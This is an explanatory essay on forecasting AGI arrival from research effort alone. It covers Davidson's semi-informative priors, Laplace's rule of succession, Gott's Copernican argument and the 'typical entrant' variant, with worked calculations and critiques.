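# Forecasting when AGI will arrive from the growth of the AI research workforce

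## What are these forecasts, and where did they come from?

Some forecasters estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive based on the effort to build it, rather than on what AI systems can do. They look at how long people have been trying to build AGI, how many researchers are working on it and how fast that number is growing. Then they compare AI with other ambitious projects whose outcome they already know.

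In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) framed the question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956. Once a year they receive a message with figures on the effort that went into AI, such as the number of researchers and the computing power they used, and confirmation that nobody has built AGI yet. The messages contain nothing about chess programs, translation or chatbots. Davidson asked what probability this person, who has more than sixty messages by 2021, should give to AGI arriving by 2036, or by any other year.

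The experiment starts in 1956 because most people date AI as a field from a conference held that year at Dartmouth College. The organisers worked from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. So the field aimed at something like AGI from the start. The argument depends on this, because if nobody had been trying, sixty years without AGI would be very weak evidence about how hard AGI is to build.

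Any probability Davidson gives for AGI by 2036 is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a reasonable person would be with so little evidence. Davidson does not suppose that AGI by then has a fixed objective chance, as rolling a six on a fair die does.

### The terms

Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of them, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A thousand specialised programs would qualify if they met this standard together. The price condition excludes a system that equals the best human at everything but costs ten times as much to run.

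The *AI research workforce* is the number of people doing AI research at a given time. Nobody keeps a register of them, so forecasters estimate the number, mostly from counts of published papers or attendance at the big conferences. These measures are imperfect, partly because a conference can become more popular without the field growing. A *researcher-year* is one year of work by one researcher, so five people working for two years contribute ten researcher-years. *Cumulative researcher-years* are the total researcher-years spent on AI up to some date.

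The workforce and the cumulative total are easy to confuse, and some later arguments depend on the difference. If a field has 10 researchers in its first year, 20 in its second and 40 in its third, its workforce in the third year is 40 and its cumulative total is 70. If the workforce stays at 40 in the fourth year, the total still rises by 57%, to 110. Similarly, when a workforce starts to grow faster, the total's growth rate takes years to catch up. The two grow at about the same rate only after a long period of steady growth.

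Davidson calls the approach an *outside view*, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A doctoral student who wants to know when the thesis will be done can list the remaining chapters and guess how long each will take. This is an *inside view*, a forecast built on a detailed account of how the thing will happen. To take the outside view, the student can ask how long earlier students in the department took. The earlier theses are the *reference class*, past cases similar enough to this one that their frequency can guide the estimate. The outside view is attractive because other people's completion times already include the delays that nobody plans for.

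The outside view doesn't determine which class is the right comparison. The choice is easy for a thesis but harder for AGI. One could pick technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, many of which exist today. Davidson's reviewers suggested, among other things, very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. That class has a much worse record, although it also includes flying to the moon, which people have achieved.

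A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. If one train in ten on a line runs late, a passenger's prior for a late train is 10%. Seeing snow on the tracks might raise that to a posterior of 40%. Davidson calls the result of the thought experiment a prior, meaning that it comes before any evidence the isolated person has not heard. Davidson notes in a footnote that it is also a posterior, because the person has already taken into account the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

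### Why leave out the visible progress?

A forecaster could use the evidence of AI progress to estimate what percentage of the way to AGI the field has come since 1956, or to list the steps that remain. Both take a lot of judgment because nobody has built AGI, and people who have seen the same systems can give very different answers. Davidson therefore proposes working out what one should believe before considering this evidence, even though it is the most interesting.

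An appendix to Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* lists what the isolated person may know: that an academic field with the explicit aim of building AGI began in 1956, that science and engineering have produced many large advances over the last few centuries, and that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle. They may also know the trends in years, researchers and computing power, and use some common sense about probability. For example, success should look less likely in the 501st year of trying, after 500 years of failure, than in the 51st year, after 50.

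These forecasts cannot use any information about the methods or achievements of AI research. This rules out extrapolating from progress in AI, comparing AI systems with people or brains, and asking AI researchers when they expect AGI. It even rules out the mild claim that AGI won't arrive in the next two years because today's systems are still some way off.

Davidson acknowledges a few exceptions to the limits on what the imagined forecaster may know. In 1956, AI was a small offshoot of computer science that might have turned out to be a fad. Someone who really went into isolation then could not have known that it would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim, so Davidson has to supply that fact too. He also allows expert opinion on whether AGI is possible, but not on when it will arrive.

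Information about AI progress enters a forecast from researcher numbers mainly through the numbers themselves, because people join a field partly when it is going well. Davidson grants that the recent fast growth in AI researchers is evidence of impressive progress, and that the models make no explicit use of this evidence. A clever person in isolation who read that the workforce had suddenly started growing fast would suspect that something in the field had started to work.

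The result is a starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that it is a 5% chance of AGI within some period, or odds of 1 to 19. The person then leaves isolation and sees a result that is twice as likely if AGI is coming in that period as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds double to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The same evidence would have led to a different answer from a different starting point, which is why the starting point deserves some care.

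The forecasts leave out some relevant evidence. In 2021, Davidson thought that the gap between the AI systems of the time and AGI should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that expert surveys should raise it for the coming decades.

Forecasting from research effort alone is sometimes not worth doing. Davidson gives the example of predicting the next iPhone's release date when the company has already announced it. A less trivial example is the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen at a fairly steady rate for a long time. Extending that trend is the best way to predict when the number will pass some threshold, and the history of other technologies adds little. So the case for starting from effort alone depends on there being no agreed measure of the distance to AGI, and the starting point matters less as such measures improve.

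Forecasters disagree about what counts as an outside view. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or similarly transformative AI and described Davidson's approach as an extreme outside view. The same heading covered a model that starts with a guess at what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, a guess Davidson would not allow. The label "outside view" is therefore a poor guide to what a given forecaster has left out, and it is better to look at the list of exclusions.

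### From 2013 to 2021

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen made an early attempt in *Predicting AGI* (2013). Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and Mennen was a student at the University of California, Berkeley. *Predicting AGI* forecasts when people will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. In a passage quoted in MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*, Fallenstein and Mennen compare this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway, which happens before take-off.

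They proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until taxiing. Its curve is highest at the start and falls slowly, so it gives a fair amount of probability to both the near future and the very distant future. They justified this choice partly with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something happens at the next opportunity, given how often it has happened so far.

Forecasts with the same median can differ greatly on how likely AGI is to arrive soon, depending on the shape of the curve. If the median is fifty years away, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years gives about a 0.4% chance of AGI in the next ten years, while the simplest Pareto curve gives about 17%. These figures only illustrate the shapes. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that someone who accepts the Pareto curve should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than someone with the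 same median and a less skewed curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord also wrote an article on Laplace's rule, which was still unpublished when Davidson's report appeared. Davidson cites it for its upper and lower bounds on the growth in the number of AI researchers, which suggests that Ord was already considering researchers as well as years.

A different argument appeared in 2018, in an online discussion about the earliest date at which AGI might plausibly arrive. One participant used the Copernican argument, the inference that an observer is probably not near the very beginning of what they observe. The usual version treats the present as a random moment in the history of AI research. The participant then suggested treating the forecaster as a random member of the field, which gives a different answer when the field is growing, and called this step more speculative. Someone made much the same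 point in a 2021 online discussion of Davidson's report. Both comments were only a few lines long, so they deserve less trust, but the idea is distinct and needs its own examination.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published Davidson's report on March 25, 2021, as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern reviewed it in full. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra was then working on an inside view of the same problem, estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it.

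In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Davidson focused on 2036 so that readers could compare the two forecasts.

Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen, and informal online discussions, with applying Laplace's rule to AGI earlier. Davidson's new step was to treat the rule as one member of a family of rules. Laplace's rule uses no information about how hard the task looked before anyone tried it, and statisticians call such a starting assumption an uninformative prior. Davidson lets the forecaster add a little information, taken from reference classes and common sense, and calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. The forecaster must also choose what counts as one attempt at AGI, which Davidson calls a *trial*.

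### Three ways of counting

The main versions of this approach differ in what they count. The simplest counts calendar years since 1956 and gives each year the same weight, however many people worked on AI that year.

The second is to count the people who enter the field and ask where a typical entrant falls in the order of entry. The invented field above had 10, 20 and then 40 researchers. If nobody left, 40 people had entered by the third year, half of them in that year. A randomly chosen entrant is therefore more likely to be a recent arrival than a founder.

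The third option, which Davidson prefers when counting research, treats each 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. In the invented field, the total goes from 10 to 30 researcher-years in the second year, which takes about 110 successive rises of 1%, and from 30 to 70 in the third, which takes about 85. Each rise needs more work than the one before. The next 1% takes 10 more researcher-years in a field that has accumulated 1,000, and 1,000 more in a field that has accumulated 100,000.

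## What does the rule of succession say about AGI?

The forecast that counts calendar years uses a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to answer a different question. If someone knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, what probability should they give to it rising tomorrow?

The share of past days on which the sun rose is a poor estimate of the probability that it will rise tomorrow. After three sunrises in a row, that share is 100%, but three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth. The same method gives a probability of zero to anything that has never happened, including AGI arriving next year, so it's useless for forecasting a new technology.

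### Deriving the rule

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance, p, of rising each day, and that the observer doesn't know p. Before the first day, the observer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For AGI, p is the chance that a year of research produces AGI, and each year without it is a failed trial.

Failures shift belief towards low values of p. If p were 10%, the chance of 64 failures in a row would be only about 0.1%. If p were 1%, the chance would be 53%, and if p were 0.1%, it would be 94%. So 64 failures nearly rule out a 10% annual chance, but they do little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

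The formula can be derived without calculus. Suppose p is a random number between 0 and 1, and each year gets its own random number from the same range. A year counts as a success if its number is below p, so each year has a chance p of success, as Laplace assumed. All n years fail exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).

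By the same argument, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m trials all fail, given that the first n did:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within the next m trials is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

When m is 1, this becomes 1/(n + 2), which is the rule of succession.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the 2 in the formula as two virtual trials, one success and one failure, that the forecaster is imagined to have seen before the real trials began. After n real failures, one of the n + 2 total trials is a success.

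### From 64 failed years to 70

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI between the Dartmouth conference and 2020. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year, or about 1.5%. It gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, for the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

The following update is this report's calculation, not Davidson's. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of AGI in 2027 would then be 1/72, and the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 would be 10/81, or about 12%.

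Most of the fall from 20% to 12% comes from having fewer years left before 2036. With only 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next ten years would have been 10/75, or about 13%. The six extra failures lowered the ten-year forecast by only one percentage point because they add little evidence to the first 64.

The start date matters more. When Davidson counted failures from 1800, around the industrial revolution, the same calculation gave about 7% for AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gave 43%. In a later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson suggests starting the count when the event becomes much more likely than before. For example, a building can't collapse before it is built, so earlier years shouldn't count. By this test, 1956 is a reasonable start date for AGI, but not the only one.

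### A 50% chance in the first year

Davidson has two objections to using the rule for AGI. One is that it gives absurd answers at the start. With no failures yet, the chance of success within m years is m/(m + 1). Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956.

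In their Dartmouth proposal, however, the founders of the field hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. A commenter raised this in the 2021 online discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Davidson doubted that even the founders would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, and thought it would have been a mistake if they had. He had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and they took more than fifty years on average, even though the list left out the many projects that failed. He did accept the founders' optimism as some reason for a higher starting probability.

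Davidson's other objection is that the rule's forecast depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural unit. If a trial is two years, the rule gives an 83% chance of AGI within the first decade. If it is one month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance rises to 120/121, or about 99%. This happens because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short that trial is.

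The choice of unit matters much less after many failures. By 2020 there had been 768 failed months, and the chance of success within the next 192 months is 192/961, which is again about 20%. But Davidson pointed out in the online discussion that the unit only stops mattering once the rule would have made it very likely that AGI had already arrived. The rule gave a 1/65 chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI using yearly trials, and a 1/769 chance using monthly trials.

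That is a bad record for a forecasting rule. Suppose someone in 1956 gave 80% probability to Laplace's rule and 20% to the claim that AGI is impossible. Sixty-four failures are certain if AGI is impossible and very unlikely under the rule, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that AGI is impossible to about 94% by the formula above (Davidson gives 92% for the same example). The probability of AGI by 2036 then falls to between 1% and 2%, even though this person started with most of their confidence in a very optimistic rule.

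### Why the early optimism doesn't wash out

The optimism of the rule's first few forecasts still matters today. Someone using the rule now, rather than in 1956, has decades of failure to learn from, but those failures remove only part of that optimism.

Suppose a second forecaster had, in 1956, given the first year only a 1% chance of success. In the version of the rule that Davidson mostly uses, each failure adds one to the denominator. By the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the second forecaster's estimate for the next year has fallen from 1/100 to 1/164, while that of Laplace's forecaster has fallen from 1/2 to 1/66. The second estimate is lower because that forecaster started out believing the project was hard, which counts for as much as another 98 failures.

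The gap between the two estimates has narrowed from a factor of 50 to about 2.5. Narrowing it to 10% would take roughly a thousand years of failure. The early optimism has little effect only once the real failures greatly outnumber the failures that the forecaster's background knowledge was equivalent to.

Davidson's later essay applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower completed in 2003. The rule gives it a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. After 19 years without a collapse, the rule still gives it a 1/21 chance, or almost 5%, of collapsing in the next year. That is far too high for a modern office building. People expect the Gherkin to stand mainly because of what they know about buildings, which the rule leaves out.

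A uniform prior is a strong assumption about p, though it may look neutral because it leaves out background knowledge. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* illustrates this with two ranges of equal width. Under a uniform prior, p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Yet many processes succeed only rarely and so belong in the first range, while it is hard to think of a reason for a process to fall in the second.

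Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It still gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year, and 82% within ten years, but its estimate falls further after failures. In Davidson's calculation, it gives about 11% for AGI by 2036, compared with Laplace's 20%. So the forecasts of two people who both claim to know nothing about how hard AGI is can differ by almost a factor of two.

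The same commenter in the 2021 discussion defended Laplace's rule, noting that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance of it arriving by 2036. That seemed close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%. Davidson replied that his 8% assumed only that there was no AGI by the end of 2020. If he also assumed no AGI by the end of 2028, his estimate fell to about 4%, less than half the figure from Laplace's rule.

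Davidson addresses this by choosing a lower first-trial probability, based on the record of past technologies. This also removes the objection about units, because a forecaster who considers how long such projects take will choose a much lower probability if a trial lasts a month than if it lasts a year.

### Removing the choice of unit

Forecasters can also fix the problem with units while keeping the rule mechanical. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years, and who want to know the chance of another ten years without one. Both have the same records and use the same rule, but the first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the second treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

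The solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter and see where the answer settles, an idea that Sevilla and Erdil credit to Eric Neyman. Suppose T years have passed without success, and divide them into N equal trials. The next t years then contain N × t/T trials. Putting these numbers into the earlier formula, the chance that all the new trials fail is:

(N + 1)/(N + N × t/T + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives:

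(1 + 1/N)/(1 + t/T + 1/N)

As N grows, 1/N shrinks to nothing, and the chance of no success settles at 1/(1 + t/T), which is the same as T/(T + t). The chance of success within the next t years is therefore:

t/(T + t)

Both seismologists now get 50%. After 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, to 2036, is 16/80, or 20%. After 70 years of failure, the chance in the next 10 years is 10/80, or 12.5%. Yearly trials give almost the same figures, because there have already been many trials.

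Sevilla and Erdil also ask which prior would be unaffected by a change of units. They suppose that successes arrive at some unknown average rate. If the forecaster's beliefs must be the same whether the rate is measured per month or per year, the prior has to be proportional to 1 divided by the rate. This prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so a rate between one and ten per century is as likely as a rate between one and ten per millennium.

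There are infinitely many such ranges, so the weights add up to infinity rather than to 100%. Updating on the evidence fixes this only if at least one success has occurred. No one has built AGI yet, so the very low rates still carry infinite weight, and the formula gives the absurd result that success will never come. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual success, which brings back t/(T + t).

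The 20% forecast depends on the added success, even though the time-invariant rule seems to follow from ignorance alone. This affects how much to trust the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil say that the added success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule will do badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

Their formula fixes the problem with units, because the answer no longer depends on the length of a trial, but it is still overconfident early on. In that early period, the answer also depends heavily on how much time has passed. One year after research begins, the formula gives a 10/11 chance of AGI within the next ten years, the same 91% as before. One month after research begins, the chance is about 99%. At the very start, when T is zero, success is certain within any future period, however short.

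Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period. They recommend Davidson's approach when good background information is available. They argue that applying the formula mechanically gives a quick estimate without a series of difficult choices. That seems fair for a first guess, but most of the disagreement about AGI is over those choices.

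### As long again

Under the time-invariant formula, the chance of success within the next t years reaches 50% when t equals T. As a rule of thumb, something that has gone on for T years therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least another T. The Copernican argument, in which the present is a random moment in the whole history of AI research, gives the same result. The version with yearly trials gives nearly the same answer, a median of n + 1 more years.

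The chance of still waiting, T/(T + t), follows a *power law*, meaning that it falls in proportion to a power of the total time elapsed. Each doubling of the total time halves the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived. This is the simplest Pareto distribution, the kind of curve that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed in 2013. After 70 years without AGI, it gives these figures:

| Further wait | Chance that AGI has still not arrived |
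|---|---|
| 10 years | 87.5% |
| 70 years | 50% |
| 210 years | 25% |
| 630 years | 10% |

The curve's tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, though the median is 70 years. Under the rule, the median time that something will continue equals the time it has already lasted, though people sometimes mistakenly call this the average. The rule also gives zero probability to AGI never arriving, because the chance of still waiting falls toward zero over time.

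Under this rule, with yearly trials, each year that passes without AGI moves the median arrival date two years later, because the year itself has passed and the median remaining wait has grown by a year. A forecaster at the end of 2020 would have put the median arrival in 2085. At the end of 2026, if AGI has still not arrived, the median would be 2097.

The rule of thumb also depends on the number of virtual successes, which controls how strongly failures count. Laplace's rule uses one. Davidson thinks half is also plausible, and he says the expected further wait is then about 2Y instead of Y. The median is longer, because with half a virtual success the chance of still waiting is the square root of T/(T + t), which doesn't fall to 50% until another 3Y have passed.

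Davidson gives an example of where this reasoning goes wrong. Someone sees a new building that has stood for about a month, so they guess that it will be demolished in another month. This is a silly forecast because they already know that most buildings last far longer than that, and seeing this one stand for a month adds almost nothing to what they know.

The inference works better when something has already lasted much longer than anyone would have expected. Davidson's later essay suggests Christianity as a possible case. For Davidson, the main reason to expect it to last a long time yet is that it has already lasted about 2,000 years. Any early guess about how long it would last now matters very little, so a median of about 2,000 more years is at least defensible.

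In Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, Issa Rice disagrees with Davidson's use of the building example. Rice agrees that someone estimating how long a building will stand should use evidence from all the other buildings they know about. But Rice argues that if they had never seen a building, guessing that it will stand another month would be wrong but reasonable, since any other method would do badly with so little data.

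This is a good defence of the rule for someone with no other evidence. It helps less with AGI, because forecasters do have other evidence. AGI itself is new, but people have spent centuries trying to build ambitious technologies, and the record of those attempts serves the same purpose as the other buildings. Even if those technologies resemble AGI only loosely, which is open to dispute, that is enough to reject a 50% chance of success in the first year, and 70 years of failure is not long enough to make that mistake unimportant. If ambitious technologies often take fifty years or more, AI research has not yet gone on much longer than we would have expected.

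## What follows if a forecaster is a typical entrant to AI research?

When Laplace's rule counts years, it gives 1957 the same weight as 2020, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. The Copernican argument leads to the same forecast, but one version of it counts people instead, which puts AGI much sooner. If a field doubles in size every five years, counting its members gives a 50% chance of AGI within five years, while counting years gives a 50% chance within about sixty.

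### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it had stood for eight years. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes Gott's account of the visit in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was there at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, and it would stand for another 24 years, three times its age. If he was there at the end, three quarters had passed, and it would stand for another two years and eight months, a third of its age. Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would be between these two lengths. It came down twenty years later.

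Gott published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and applied it to the human species, estimating with 95% confidence that its total lifespan would be 0.2 million to 8 million years. The principle is named after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth does not have a special place at the centre of the universe. Gott similarly assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which someone happens to observe something.

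As a formula, the chance that something will last for at least Y times its present age from now is:

1/(1 + Y)

If the age is T and the further wait is t, then Y is t/T and the formula becomes T/(T + t), the same as the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. One participant in the 2018 online discussion about the earliest plausible date for AGI applied the rule to the 62 years since the Dartmouth conference, which gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2080. Gott's middle half runs from about 2039 to 2204.

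The participant also calculated a yearly chance of 0.81% by dividing 50% by 62. For the next year, this is too low by a factor of two, since Gott's formula gives 1/63, or about 1.6%. Caves shows that the yearly rate implied by the formula is always 1 divided by the field's current age, so it is about 1/62 in 2018 and falls to 0.81% only in 2080, when the field would be 124 years old.

### From years to people

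Suppose that N people enter AI research before AGI arrives, numbered in order of entry, and that a forecaster in the field is number r. If the forecaster has no reason to think they entered early or late, r is equally likely to be anything from 1 to N. It then has a 50% chance of falling in the first half of the list, a 10% chance of falling in the first tenth, and in general a 1/k chance of being no more than N/k.

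If r is no more than N/k, then N is at least k times r. So there is a 1/k chance that the number of people who have ever entered the field will grow k-fold before AGI arrives. If that number doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years, and the chance of still having no AGI is:

2^(−t/d)

If d is five years, the chance of AGI is 50% within five years, 75% within ten and 94% within twenty. The participant in the 2018 discussion gave the first two figures and summed up the result as AGI by 2030. The formula gives 81% for the twelve years from the end of 2018 to the end of 2030.

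Each year without AGI lengthens the expected wait in the old forecast, which counts years, but the expected wait stays constant in the new one, which counts people in a steadily growing field. A person who joins in 1990 gets a 50% chance of AGI within one doubling, and so does a person who joins in 2026, after 36 more years of failure. Those failures still count as evidence for a longer wait, but growth in the field exactly offsets their effect.

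Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, makes a similar argument in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021). Turchin dates the start of AI research to 1951, 67 years before 2018, and adds another 67 years to 2018 to get a 50% date of 2085. Turchin then notes that the number of AI researchers has recently grown tenfold, divides the 67 years by ten, and gets about seven years, or 2025.

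That division is valid if the workforce is ten times its average size since 1951, rather than ten times its size a few years earlier. At ten times the average, it would take 6.7 years to do as much work as in the previous 67. The shortcut is still roughly consistent with five-year doublings, because a field that has doubled every five years for a long time has about nine times as many people as its average over the previous 67 years. Turchin calls this method "even more speculative" than the paper's others, and uses it as one of several reasons to take an arrival of AGI before 2030 seriously.

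### Deciding on a career in AI

Imagine a student who is about to enter AI research and expects to work for forty years. The student would like to know whether AGI will arrive during that career. If annual entry to the field grows by a fraction g each year, the share of all entrants who join in the last t years before AGI is:

1 − (1 + g)^(−t)

In one forecast, Davidson assumes that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11% a year until 2036. At that rate, about 65% of everyone who enters the field before AGI joins in the final ten years, and about 98% in the final forty. At 4.3% a year, which is closer to the long-run growth of research in general, about 81% join in the final forty years. These percentages are calculated from the formula and are not published forecasts. They assume that growth has been steady for a long time and continues until AGI.

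A student who thinks of themselves as a typical entrant would therefore be about 98% confident of seeing AGI before retiring. Counting 70 years of failure up to the end of 2026 gives a probability of only 40/110, or about 36%, for the same forty years. The difference comes entirely from which list the student imagines being drawn from, not from anything they have learned about AI.

The calculation doesn't use any date. If entry grows at 11% a year until AGI arrives, 98% of the entrants join in the last forty years, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2300. The argument looks so strong because the result is the same for any arrival date, but this also causes most of its problems.

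### Each researcher-year as a trial

The typical-entrant forecast is almost the same as the one from Laplace's rule with each researcher-year as a trial. After n failed trials, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m also fail. When n is large, this is very close to n/(n + m), the current total divided by the future total. If the total has grown k-fold, this ratio is 1/k, which is also the chance given by assuming a uniform rank. The typical-entrant forecast counts people as they enter and Laplace's rule counts each year they work, but the two totals grow at the same rate in a steadily growing field.

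Davidson includes this case in a table that shows how much the answer from Laplace's rule depends on its inputs. Changing the trial from a calendar year to a researcher-year raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. Steady growth of about 8% a year in cumulative researcher-years would give 71%, because the total would grow 3.4-fold over the sixteen years from the end of 2020, and 1 − 1/3.4 is about 71%. This growth rate is a reconstruction, and Davidson may have used a different growth path. Growth of 11% a year would give 81%.

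Davidson warns that the values in the table are not trustworthy, because they all assume a 50% chance of success on the first trial. That assumption was already hard to defend when the first trial was a year of work by the whole field, and it is harder still when the first trial is a year of work by one person. Davidson's researcher-based model uses a much lower first-trial probability and counts percentage increases in total researcher-years as trials.

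Treating a forecaster's rank among all entrants as uniformly random hides this assumption, since nobody who reasons this way mentions a first trial. But the tenth person to enter the field in 1956 could have used the same argument to conclude that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before the twentieth person joined. If that conclusion seems absurd, it is unclear why the same reasoning would be sound for the hundred-thousandth person.

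### How has the forecast done so far?

The 2018 version is now old enough to check. With five-year doublings, there are 1.6 doublings between the end of 2018 and the end of 2026, so the formula gives a 67% chance that AGI would have arrived by then. Turchin's 50% date of 2025 has also passed.

If 2026 ends without AGI, that will be weak evidence against the argument. Counting people gave a 33% chance of no AGI over the same eight years, compared with 89% from counting years since 1956. By Bayes' rule, the outcome would favour counting years by about 2.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two methods equally good would then give the typical-entrant version a weight of about 27%.

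The longer record is much worse for the argument, which implies a 50% chance that AGI arrives during each doubling of the number of past entrants. By that reasoning, the chance of ten doublings without AGI, or roughly thousandfold growth, is about one in a thousand.

A defender can answer that this record was inevitable. Until AGI arrives, everyone who used the argument more than one doubling ago and expected AGI within one doubling will have been wrong. But they were few, because the field was small. On this view, they were unlucky to be early, and a forecaster today should expect to be in the larger group that comes later.

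### Most people right on few of the dates

An invented field makes this defence easier to assess. A thousand people join the field in its first five years, and the number of entrants doubles in each five-year period after that. The field succeeds after fifty years, by which time about a million people have joined. When each of them joined, they predicted with 75% confidence that the field would succeed within ten years.

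Three quarters of these people were right, because three quarters of them joined in the last ten years. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated when judged person by person. But all the forecasts made in the first forty of the fifty years were wrong, so a forecast from a random date had an 80% chance of being wrong, despite its stated confidence of 75%.

The person-by-person score would have been the same whether the field succeeded after thirty years or after a hundred. Because a good score is guaranteed in advance, a person who joins in a particular year can't use it to learn whether that year is one of the last ten before the field succeeds. Everyone who joins in the same year is right or wrong together, so a hundred thousand people who made the forecast in 2018 amount to one test of it.

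In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) objects to Gott's original argument. Caves accepts that in a large collection of things in progress, picked without regard to age, half are in the first half of their lives and will last at least as long as they already have. Caves calls this trivial. It describes the collection, and it stops applying to any one member once someone knows that member's age. The right forecast is then whatever one already believed about how long such things last, with durations shorter than the member's current age ruled out.

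In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, the six bets together had an expected profit for Gott of $3,000 and only an 11% chance of a net loss. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets." When Caves contacted the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages, so Gott would have lost every bet.

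Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog from the sample, and Caves had picked the oldest. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on a sample chosen without regard to age, the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993, the day his original paper appeared. The 95% formula predicts that a leader will stay in power for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they have already served. It was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still open.

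This result supports the claim that Caves already accepts, but it gives little support to a forecast for a single leader whose time in office is known. AI research is likewise a single case whose age is known. The range is also so wide that its success is weak evidence about the middle of the distribution. For AI in 2018, the range would have run from a year and a half to about 2,400 years.

People argued about the dogs in the 2018 discussion too. The participant who had proposed the forecast thought the bet unfair, because the Copernican argument is statistical and a few unusually old dogs can't refute it. Someone else answered that the dogs show how much a little more information, such as knowing that a dog is among the oldest, can improve a forecast. On that view, a Copernican forecast may be a reasonable place to start, but almost any other evidence should change it a lot. This seems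 right, so assuming that a forecaster is a typical entrant provides only a weak prior.

### What must one believe about the total?

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the Copernican argument gives only a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. A forecast also requires a prior over how many people will enter the field before AGI.

Suppose only two totals are possible, 100,000 and one million, and a forecaster thinks them equally likely. The forecaster then learns that they are the 50,000th entrant. If they are a random member of the list, the chance of having exactly that number is 1 in 100,000 under the smaller total and 1 in a million under the larger. The smaller total is now ten times as likely as the larger, so its probability rises from 50% to about 91%.

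Some philosophers would first apply the *self-indication assumption*, the view that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more people like oneself. A world with a million entrants has ten times as many places for someone to occupy, so finding oneself in one of them is ten times as likely, which favours the larger total by ten to one. The forecaster's rank then favours the smaller total by ten to one, so the probability returns to 50%.

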